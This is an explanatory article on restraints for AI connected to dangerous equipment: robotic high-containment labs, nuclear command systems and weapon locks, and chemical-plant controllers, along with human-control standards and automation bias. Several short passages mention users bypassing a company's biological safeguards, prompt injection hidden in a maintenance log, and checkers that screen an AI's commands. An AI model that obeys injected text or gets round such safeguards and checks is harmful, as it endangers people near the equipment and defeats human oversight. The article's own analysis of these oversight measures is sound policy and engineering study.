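# Restraints on giving AI control of dangerous laboratories, nuclear weapons and chemical plants

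## Dangerous equipment and the ways AI can be connected to it

A hazardous physical system is equipment or a facility whose misuse or failure could kill many people. The usual examples are high-containment laboratories, nuclear weapons and toxic-chemical plants. States, engineers and owners restrain these systems with licences, locks, approval procedures, suppliers' checks on buyers, and automatic shutdown devices. Many of these restraints are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), which has begun to help run some of the equipment. Whether an old restraint still works when an AI model gives the command depends a good deal on how the model is connected to the equipment.

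The definition covers both failure and misuse because equipment can be misused while working properly. A storage tank that leaks has failed, but a missile that someone launches without authority may work exactly as its builders intended. A computer that holds a model with deep knowledge of chemistry is not a hazardous physical system in this sense, but it can become part of one when someone connects it to a chemical plant.

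### Three examples

Robots have handled live viruses for about two decades in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four containment levels. Southern Research, a non-profit institute in Alabama, moved an automated liquid handler into its BSL-3 laboratory in the early 2000s. By 2005 it had screened 100,000 compounds against the virus that causes SARS, according to *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (Rasmussen, Sanders and colleagues, 2024). Staff designed the procedures that the machines ran. A 2003 article, *Global Screening for Human Viral Pathogens*, had already called for fully robotic virology laboratories modelled on nuclear "hot cells", sealed chambers in which operators handle radioactive material remotely.

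Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *UK's first high-security robotic AI lab opens at LSTM* (2026) announced the official opening of a £20 million facility in September 2026. The lab works at Containment Level 3, the British counterpart of BSL-3. Pharmaceutical Technology lists salmonella and tuberculosis among the pathogens that scientists can handle there, so its work is not limited to viruses. The label "robotic AI lab" could cover both software that reads images and software that moves the pipettes, and the difference matters a great deal when considering restraints.

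The second example is a nuclear-armed missile. The relevant system extends well beyond the missile to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Conventional software already steers missiles in flight. The dispute is about what role AI should have in the earlier steps, from the first warning to the order to launch.

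The third is a chemical plant whose tanks and pipes hold enough poisonous liquid or gas to harm people beyond the fence. Operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, runs such a plant from minute to minute. The best-documented AI case comes from a similar kind of plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials uses a learning algorithm to run a tower that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene is mainly a fire and explosion hazard, but AI can be connected to a toxic plant in much the same way.

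### From a model's output to a physical effect

A model produces text or numbers, which can't hurt anyone unless people or other systems act on them. The path from output to harm has six stages: text, instruction, software interface, control signal, actuator and material. Suppose a language model supervising a distillation column writes the text "reduce the feed by a tenth". A program or a person turns this into an instruction that specifies a pump and a number. A software interface in the plant's control system accepts the instruction, and a controller converts it into a control signal, typically a small current or a digital message. The signal moves an actuator, here a valve or a pump drive, which changes the flow of material.

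In the virus laboratory, the same stages are, in order, a written protocol, scheduling software, a motor, a pipetting arm and liquid containing virus. For the missile, they are an assessment, an order, communication links, the launch equipment and the warhead.

Industrial engineers describe this path with the Purdue model, which ranks a company's networks by their distance from the physical process. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six allied countries, reports that predictive machine-learning models typically appear at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. Language models are therefore usually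 on the networks farthest from the physical equipment, but whoever configured the network chose that separation, and someone can reverse it.

AI can join the path in three roles. An adviser informs a person, who decides what to do and does it, so the adviser's output stops at the text stage. A planner writes instructions that people or machines carry out, so its output reaches the second or third stage. A controller operates the equipment directly, and nobody translates or retypes its output before it becomes a control signal.

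The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes researchers using AI to analyse genome data, where the AI gives advice, and autonomous laboratories that can run experiments with little or no active human participation, where it does more than advise. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the areas AI is already entering. The table gives one case of each role in each example and marks which cases are real.

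| Role | Virus laboratory | Nuclear-armed missile | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A model analyses genome data for a scientist (in use) | A model sorts intelligence and warning data for officers (entering use, by NTI's account) | A model recommends valve settings and operators type them in (ENEOS, trial phase) |
| Planner | A model writes an experiment and robots run it (an illustration, for high containment) | A model drafts targeting options for staff to judge (an illustration; AI support for targeting is entering use) | A language model proposes a way out of a fault and ordinary controllers act on it (simulation) |
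| Controller | A model moves the pipetting arm and picks each next step from the last result (an illustration) | A model arms or launches the missile (no publicly known case) | A learning algorithm moves the valves itself (ENEOS, in routine use) |

The ENEOS tower appears twice because its algorithm moved from the first role, adviser, to the last, controller. Operators used to adjust two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), engineers trained the algorithm on a simulator, and then for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The company then connected the algorithm so that it could adjust the valves itself. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, reports that the algorithm ran the tower for 35 days without a break in early 2022 and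 that ENEOS formally adopted it the following year. An ENEOS manager said that more than four years had passed without a model-related problem, but he was speaking at Yokogawa's own conference and Yokogawa sponsored the article that reported it, so the claim is weaker evidence than an independent report would be. The description of the design is easier to believe. The algorithm works within fixed limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off.

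The planner role has the most precise description. In the scheme of Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, a language model proposes an action $\hat a_t$ when a fault occurs, and a separate checker computes a verdict

$$z_t = V(x_t, \hat a_t, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{M}),$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the plant, $\mathcal{K}$ a store of knowledge about that particular plant, and $\mathcal{M}$ a model of how the plant responds. The action goes ahead only if the verdict is "accept". After a rejection the language model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed budget, and then an engineered fallback takes over. The language model's justification for its proposal is not an input to $V$, so eloquence gains it nothing.

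The choice of checker then matters a great deal. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared several checkers on a simulated acetone plant, using 20 fault scenarios and four language models. Without an AI agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reduced that to 13 with no check on its commands and to 7 when deterministic rules screened them. When a language model judged the commands instead, there were 15 stops, more than with no check. The other three models had 5 to 8 stops when their commands were checked. These figures measure lost production more than danger, because the agents were not allowed to bypass the plant's 11 independent safety functions.

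Using an AI as a planner also doesn't determine whether a person must approve its actions. The simulated plant carried out commands that passed the check with no operator involved. A system has a human in the loop if it can't act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts while a person watches and can stop it. The ENEOS tower went from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop.

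Researchers have also tested language models as controllers. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) report that one performed about as well as a PID controller, the standard feedback device in the process industries, though it sometimes failed to follow instructions and approximated the dynamics only roughly. A year later, the tutorial they co-wrote described language models as unsuitable for direct control because their output is partly random. CISA advises that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The controller that runs a tower at Yokkaichi is a much narrower algorithm, trained for one task on one column.

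NTI points out that AI which only advises can still shape how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and weigh their options in a crisis. A false warning that a president believes may do more harm than a bad valve setting that an interlock blocks, so the three roles are not a scale of danger.

### What a restraint acts on, and how it breaks

Restraints on these systems act on one of five targets: the model, the connection, the operator, the equipment or the material.

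Training a model to refuse certain requests restrains only that model, and users can sometimes get around such safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic described working scientists who had bypassed its biological safeguards, without claiming that the scientists meant harm. A restraint on the connection limits what the model can reach without changing the model. CISA recommends that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it standing access back in. This works well for an AI that only gives advice, but it prevents an AI from controlling the plant. Restraints on the operator include training, vetting and the federal registration that US law requires for possession of a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on an official list).

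Some restraints act on the equipment itself. These include the permissive action link, which is the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, and the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings a chemical process to a safe state when it passes its limits. Other restraints act on the material. A policy the White House issued in November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that verify both the customer and the sequence. A chemical company can also limit the material by keeping less of a poison on site.

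The order matters for AI because restraints on equipment and material work largely the same way whether a person or a program gives the command. A coded lock stays shut when either enters the wrong code, and a tank that holds less poison can release less. Vetting works only on someone who can be vetted, and training one model to refuse doesn't ensure that the next model will.

Restraints also differ in how they can be broken. Someone who breaks a rule risks a fine, a lost licence or prison, but the rule does not physically prevent the act. A procedure, such as requiring two people to agree, fails if they collude or if the second person signs in haste without checking. A physical barrier stops anyone who cannot get past it. The Liverpool laboratory has both a rule and a barrier. *Britain launches first terror-proof, high-security robotics lab to fight the next pandemic*, from iiCON, the consortium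 behind the project, describes a steel-clad facility that meets the "Schedule Five" requirements for biohazard security. CISA's principles are not a rule, because compliance is voluntary.

AI strains rules, two-person checks and barriers in different ways. A model cannot be fined, so a rule affects it only through the people and companies responsible for it. Requiring two officers to agree protects against one bad judgement because they judge separately, but two copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake. Barriers seem sturdier, but many modern interlocks are programmable devices on a network. If an intruder can reprogram an interlock, it is only about as secure as the plant's passwords. *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* (StJohn-Green, 2019) starts from the first reported cyber-attack on a safety instrumented system.

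### Safety against accident, security against malice

That attack was a problem for two professions, safety and security. Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidents caused by things like worn parts, wrong readings and honest mistakes, while security is protection against people who mean harm. The two share an aim, but Menon and Vidalis (2022), in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, observe that they have different techniques, risk assessments and cultures, which can lead to conflict.

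An outside door, for example, should stay locked against a thief but must open in a fire. Security Management's *Don't Lock in Fire Code Violations* (2005) describes the American compromise, in which the owner may lock the door against entry but people inside must be able to leave without a key, a tool or special knowledge. Electric locks raise the same conflict when the power fails. FacilitiesNet's *Door Hardware Selection Must Consider Occupant Safety and Security* explains that a "fail-safe" lock then opens and a "fail-secure" lock stays shut, so the buyer has to decide in advance which danger is greater.

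Restricting access to controls can sometimes lead to deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015, according to French investigators cited in The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525*, a co-pilot used the same protection to lock his captain out and destroy the aircraft.

AI controllers bring the same dilemma to industrial plants. A remote override improves safety by letting engineers halt a model that misbehaves, but it weakens security by giving attackers another way in. AI also blurs the distinction between safety and security, because an accident and an attack can both send a valve a well-formed command from an authorised source. A language model may invent a sensor reading by accident, or it may obey a hostile instruction hidden in a maintenance log. The second problem is known as prompt injection, and Vyas and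 colleagues call it a credible threat once a model reads plant text.

### Restraints written for people

Legislators and engineers wrote most of these restraints for human operators. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the select-agent programme, which covers only certain agents and toxins. The new policy on synthetic DNA places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models that may help design an order. CISA says that current technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial plants, and insists that humans remain responsible for functional safety. NTI warns that nuclear safety reviewers have assumed that human judgement stays central to decisions, which may no longer be true.

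The restraints do not necessarily lapse when a model takes over. A licence condition that requires a trained operator might forbid an AI controller outright, be satisfied by one trained employee who watches a screen while the model works, or not cover the model at all. The answer varies from one restraint to the next, and the text often leaves it open because nobody had to consider the question.

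## Human control: when does a person really decide?

Many of the rules that limit AI around dangerous equipment in effect require a person to make the decision. Officials, engineers and campaigners use several terms for this, and an arrangement can fit one term but not another.

### Names for human control

"In the loop" means that a person approves an action before the system takes it, and "on the loop" means that the person can only step in to stop the system. Both terms describe the order of events, but not what the person knows, how long he has, or whether he understands what he is approving.

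The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013, and governments have never agreed on a definition. The best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it ("tracking"), and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for its effects ("tracing").

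The United States uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this standard doesn't require manual control of the weapon, or even a human in the loop. But a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

Suppose a ship's captain spends an hour confirming that no civilian aircraft are nearby, then switches on a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. Nobody approves the individual shots, so no human is in the loop, but the captain has probably exercised appropriate judgment in the American sense. Now suppose an officer approves 300 targets in an eight-hour shift, with no information except the software's recommendation. He is in the loop for every target, but he has decided much less than the captain.

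American weapon categories can also obscure how much a person really decides. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but this category includes weapons that find possible targets, point them out to the operator, and time the shot. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if a person selects the target, even though software may do nearly all the work that leads to the choice.

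### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Designers must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Its interface must show trained operators which actions they control and which the system controls, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

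Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets restarts the process. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are some weapons that act under an operator's supervision, such as those that intercept fast or massed attacks on crewed bases and ships, provided they do not target people.

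The directive is mostly a set of procedures. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version missed a chance to clarify the old one's ambiguities, including the phrase about human judgment.

It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, this leaves out a computer that warns of an attack, and perhaps software that recommends targets, although both can determine what a person decides. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, argues that the whole chain of software leading to a strike should itself count as a weapon system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a draft by House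 legislators would instead have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews afterwards. The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but doesn't identify which clauses to change. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a human on the loop would satisfy. It neither removes nor protects the requirement for human judgment. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that a rushed revision would shorten testing and limit operators' judgment.

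No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In mid-September, Arab News still described the directive by its 2023 wording. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the Pentagon's timetable for a new command for unmanned weapons and listed no date for the directive. This is only weak evidence, and an unpublished revision could exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public.

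### The Senate committee's framework

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in a draft defence bill that was still far from becoming law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the features the draft would require of autonomous weapons and military AI.

Human operators must be able to supervise the system, which is the minimum for having a human on the loop. The value of this supervision depends on how many systems each person has to watch.

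A person must also be able to intervene or stop the operation. A stop button works on a drone that circles for an hour before it strikes, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight or gas that has left a tank. For most hazardous physical systems, the chance to stop therefore has to come before the launch or release.

The draft requires a fail-safe that allows manual control. This helps only if somebody can still do the job by hand, and people lose skills they don't practise. The committee seems to have recognised the problem, because another provision requires the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills.

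Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data. If all of it comes from the system they are monitoring, a faulty sensor will mislead both the system and its controllers. Monitoring may also lapse after delivery. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that in a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs once it was in use.

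Finally, the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Investigators might use them afterwards to show that human control was a sham, though the records can't help the operator at the moment of decision. If the logs also included the operator's responses, an investigator could see how long he spent on each recommendation and how often he refused one. An operator who approved every recommendation in four seconds was probably not using his own judgment.

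All of these concern the equipment and its paperwork. Gillibrand's bill lists what the person should have: training in the system's limits, information about the basis for its outputs, the authority and "practical ability" to stop the system, and a procedure for reporting doubts to superiors.

### Four tests of a real decision

Neither list quite captures what makes an approval a decision. Four tests come closer:

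- **Time.** Can the person examine the case before he has to answer?
- **Independent information.** Does he know something relevant that did not come from the machine?
- **Competence.** Could he recognise a wrong recommendation if he saw one?
- **Authority to refuse.** Can he say no without breaking a rule or damaging his career?

Gillibrand's list covers competence and authority well. It doesn't mention time, except perhaps through "practical ability". It requires an account of why the machine reached its conclusion, but that account still comes from the machine, so it isn't independent information.

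Some arithmetic shows why independence matters so much. Suppose a warning system makes one assessment a day. The chance that an attack is under way at any given assessment is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99% of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the assessments when there is no attack. These numbers are invented, but they describe what sounds like an excellent machine. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given alarm is real is

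$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times 0.00001}{0.99\times 0.00001+0.001\times 0.99999}\approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. Over roughly 274 years, the system would meet one real attack on average and raise about 100 false alarms. Attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

An officer who sees only the machine's output adds a step without improving the evidence. If he approves every alarm, about 99% of those he passes on are false. If he rejects half of them at random, he halves the false alarms but also misses half of the real attacks, and each alarm he passes on is still only 1% likely to be real.

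Suppose he also has a separate radar that detects 95% of real attacks, raises false alarms 5% of the time, and makes its errors independently of the first system. If the radar shows nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about 1 in 1,900. If it confirms the alarm, the probability rises to about 16%, which is alarming but far from certain. A second screen fed by the same satellite would not change the probability of an attack.

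An officer could also improve on the machine by reasoning better from the same data, for instance by allowing for how rare attacks are, if the machine's designers failed to. But engineers could build that correction into the software, so a lasting reason to keep him there has to be something he knows that the machine doesn't.

### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, refused to report the warning as a confirmed strike. As Arab News recounts, he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

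Petrov passes the information test, partly because of his own knowledge. The system showed him five missiles, but he already knew how a nuclear war would probably begin. Many years later, he also told the BBC that radar operators had registered no missiles. He was competent to doubt the system and had a few minutes to do so.

Petrov's case is awkward for the authority test because he broke protocol. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC, and he thought nobody would have objected if he had passed the warning on. He was also never certain that the alarm was false, and later put the odds at about even. The episode shows one officer making a good decision against the rules of his job, which does not prove that having a human in the loop works, though people often cite it as proof.

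Whether Petrov prevented a war is also less certain than popular accounts suggest. His task was to report what the system showed, and others would have decided whether to retaliate. They might also have doubted a warning of only five missiles.

### Hundreds of approvals a day

The officer who reviews 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each if he takes no breaks. He might pass the competence test and have formal authority to refuse, but he fails the time test. He probably fails the information test too, because he could hardly consult another source in 96 seconds even if one existed.

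Suppose a reviewer gets 300 recommendations a day and 30 of them are wrong. If he rejects 5% of all the recommendations more or less at random, to show that he is paying attention, he will stop one or two of the wrong ones. The other 28 or 29 will go through, each logged as approved by a human.

Human approval may already have become cursory in military targeting. Arab News reports that Israeli analysts together produced about 50 targets a year before they used machine-learning systems, and as many as 100 a day with them. The Israeli outlet +972 described only cursory human checks in the use of a system called Lavender, and its unnamed sources said each target got about 20 seconds. The Israeli military has disputed +972's account.

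Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, and whether people really decide depends on what they do with the time the tools save.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a person with time and good information may defer to the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. The person may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission) or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission).

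In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it missed, while students without it caught 97% of the same events. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted those instructions.

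Students in a simulator may behave differently from professionals, but radiologists show a similar pattern. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were much less affected by wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell by nearly half, from 82% to 46%.

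The largest study of a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), whose first author, Michael Horowitz, had run the Pentagon's policy. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice attributed to a human or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it, so the study can't establish that a short course would make an officer more credulous. The participants were also members of the public, who faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

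*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors were given six written cases and advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it evidently didn't stop wrong advice from misleading doctors.

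None of these experiments involved an irreversible action. Fear of a catastrophe might make people more careful, but it might equally make them reluctant to overrule a warning. Still, the evidence suggests that the competence test should be practical. Managers could insert known errors into the recommendations and count how many the operator catches.

### The case against human approval

Requiring approval takes time that operators sometimes don't have. A crew under attack from dozens of missiles can't consider each one, which is presumably why Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review. Delay can be dangerous in slower processes too. In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.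 The memo concerns approvals to field equipment, not decisions to fire, but the same reasoning applies to both.

Human involvement can also make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was the better judge and to worsen them when the AI was. If the AI is more accurate, an operator who overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

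This argument is strong for tasks that people and machines perform thousands of times, where we can check who was right, but much weaker for nuclear warning. The calculation above assumed that the system detects 99% of attacks, and nobody can measure that figure without a record of real nuclear attacks. Engineers can run simulations, but those include only the attacks, and the odd reflections of sunlight, that their designers thought of.

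The argument that human approval takes too long applies mainly to protective actions. When pressure in a chemical reactor rises past its limit, an automatic system should close the feed valve at once, because waiting for approval could kill people and an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. Starting a hazardous reaction or releasing a weapon is different, because a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. It therefore makes sense to require human approval for dangerous actions but not for steps that make equipment safe. This rule is harder to apply when each side can describe its action as protective, as a state might if it believed that missiles were already on their way.

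## How nuclear weapons are locked against unauthorised use

The people who look after the American nuclear arsenal follow an "always/never" rule. A weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate otherwise, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons.

### Why each half makes the other harder

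A pair of switches shows the difficulty. Suppose one switch stands between a weapon and its detonation. It closes by accident with probability $p$ and fails to close on command with probability $q$. An engineer worried about accidents adds a second, identical switch in series, so that both have to close. If the two fail independently,

$$P(\text{accident}) = p^2, \qquad P(\text{dud}) = 1-(1-q)^2 \approx 2q.$$

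If $p$ and $q$ are both 1 in 1,000, the second switch cuts the chance of an accident to 1 in a million but doubles the chance of a dud to about 2 in 1,000. Wiring the switches in parallel, so that either is enough, does the reverse. Three switches of which any two suffice would cut both chances from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million, so the two halves of the rule don't contradict each other. But each improvement adds expense, weight and parts to maintain.

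Disputes over these safeguards were mostly about the risk that a weapon would fail to detonate when it was meant to. In the late 1950s, the Army resisted extra sensors on missile warheads because another switch would make them less reliable, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Improvements that the designers thought urgent then took years, sometimes decades, to win approval and money.

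The US military also has numerical measures of "always". The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes an instruction that defines one of these as the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to commit the weapon. Hesitating over a genuine order counts as a failure under this measure.

In the American programme, safety, security and use control developed as separate disciplines. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces their history from 1949. Use control consists of devices and procedures that allow authorised use and obstruct any other. *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the Department of Defense directive that governs all three, defines use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and adds that "prevent" does not imply absolute assurance.

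### Two people and a code

The oldest barrier still in use is the two-person rule. At least two vetted people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to an American nuclear weapon, and each must be able to notice the other doing something wrong. The vetting includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a search of the personnel file and an interview. Missile crews apply the same idea to launching. The Titan II missile needed two keys turned at once, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

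Around 1960 the United States was stationing nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe, and a few American guards were often the main protection against their misuse. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, recalled telling one soldier, who did not know what he would do in an emergency, to shoot the bombs. The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun* recounts the story from a Sandia documentary. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might fire one. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to put locks on them.

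A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered PALs for all weapons assigned to NATO commands in Europe, American and allied. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might achieve in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It could stop a psychotic individual, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to someone who had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would work well against a psychotic individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but could not fully protect a seized weapon unless it destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Fitting the whole European stockpile would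 cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

Wiesner also saw that the lock moved the "always" problem from the weapon to the communications link. The lock was simple and would hardly reduce the weapon's own reliability, but the weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from headquarters. In an emergency, he wrote, commanders could release the codes to the American officer in the field, and control would then be exactly what it had been before. A PAL therefore stops a crew from using its weapon only as long as someone else keeps the code.

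Long-range missiles took longer to get locks. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the European programme priority over almost everything else. Five months later, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until engineers had reported on feasibility. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that once Minuteman had a code, the Air Force kept it set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Today the crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons.

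Some weapons also have a system that lets a crew disable them without violence, and some have one that automatically wrecks critical components if it detects tampering. The automatic system needs no human approval, which makes sense because it can only break the weapon.

### Intent, flight and fire

Codes guard against unauthorised use, but nuclear weapons also need protection against accidents, such as a bomb falling out of an aircraft. In the early 1950s an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the bomb until shortly before use. Later in the decade designers gave up this separation for "sealed-pit" weapons, which were ready faster and needed less maintenance. They relied on switches instead to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

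On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. A Sandia engineer who later reviewed the accident found that three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb had been damaged or had operated during the fall, and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The sensors that were supposed to detect the conditions of a real attack were part of the problem. Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that a bomb experiences nearly the same conditions whether a crew drops it deliberately or by accident.

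Sandia's engineers responded with a design that surrounds the critical parts with a barrier against stray electrical energy. Each gateway through the barrier has a "strong link", a switch built to survive crashes and fires. One opens only for a distinctive pattern of pulses that stands for human intent. The weapon does not store this pattern, and the rules require a person to enter it. A wrong pattern locks the switch in the safe position. The other strong link opens when sensors detect the expected flight path. A ballistic missile's path leaves the atmosphere and re-enters it, which is hard to imitate on the ground.

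No switch survives every fire, so the design also includes a "weak link", a component that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature or stress than the barrier. A fire hot enough to destroy the strong link should already have disabled the bomb. Donnell calls this "assured safety", meaning that the weapon stays safe even in accidents its designers never imagined, because its safety depends on the melting point of a material. He argues that testing alone could not have provided this assurance, since no number of crash tests could cover every possible accident.

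### One in a billion

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, set numerical limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces the wording. The probability must not exceed 1 in a billion over a bomb's lifetime in normal storage and operation, or 1 in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire. Both limits remain in the current handbook.

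Both limits apply only before the weapon receives the signal that begins arming it, and Walske wrote them for detonations caused by malfunctioning components. If a president orders an attack by mistake, the resulting detonation doesn't violate the 1968 criteria.

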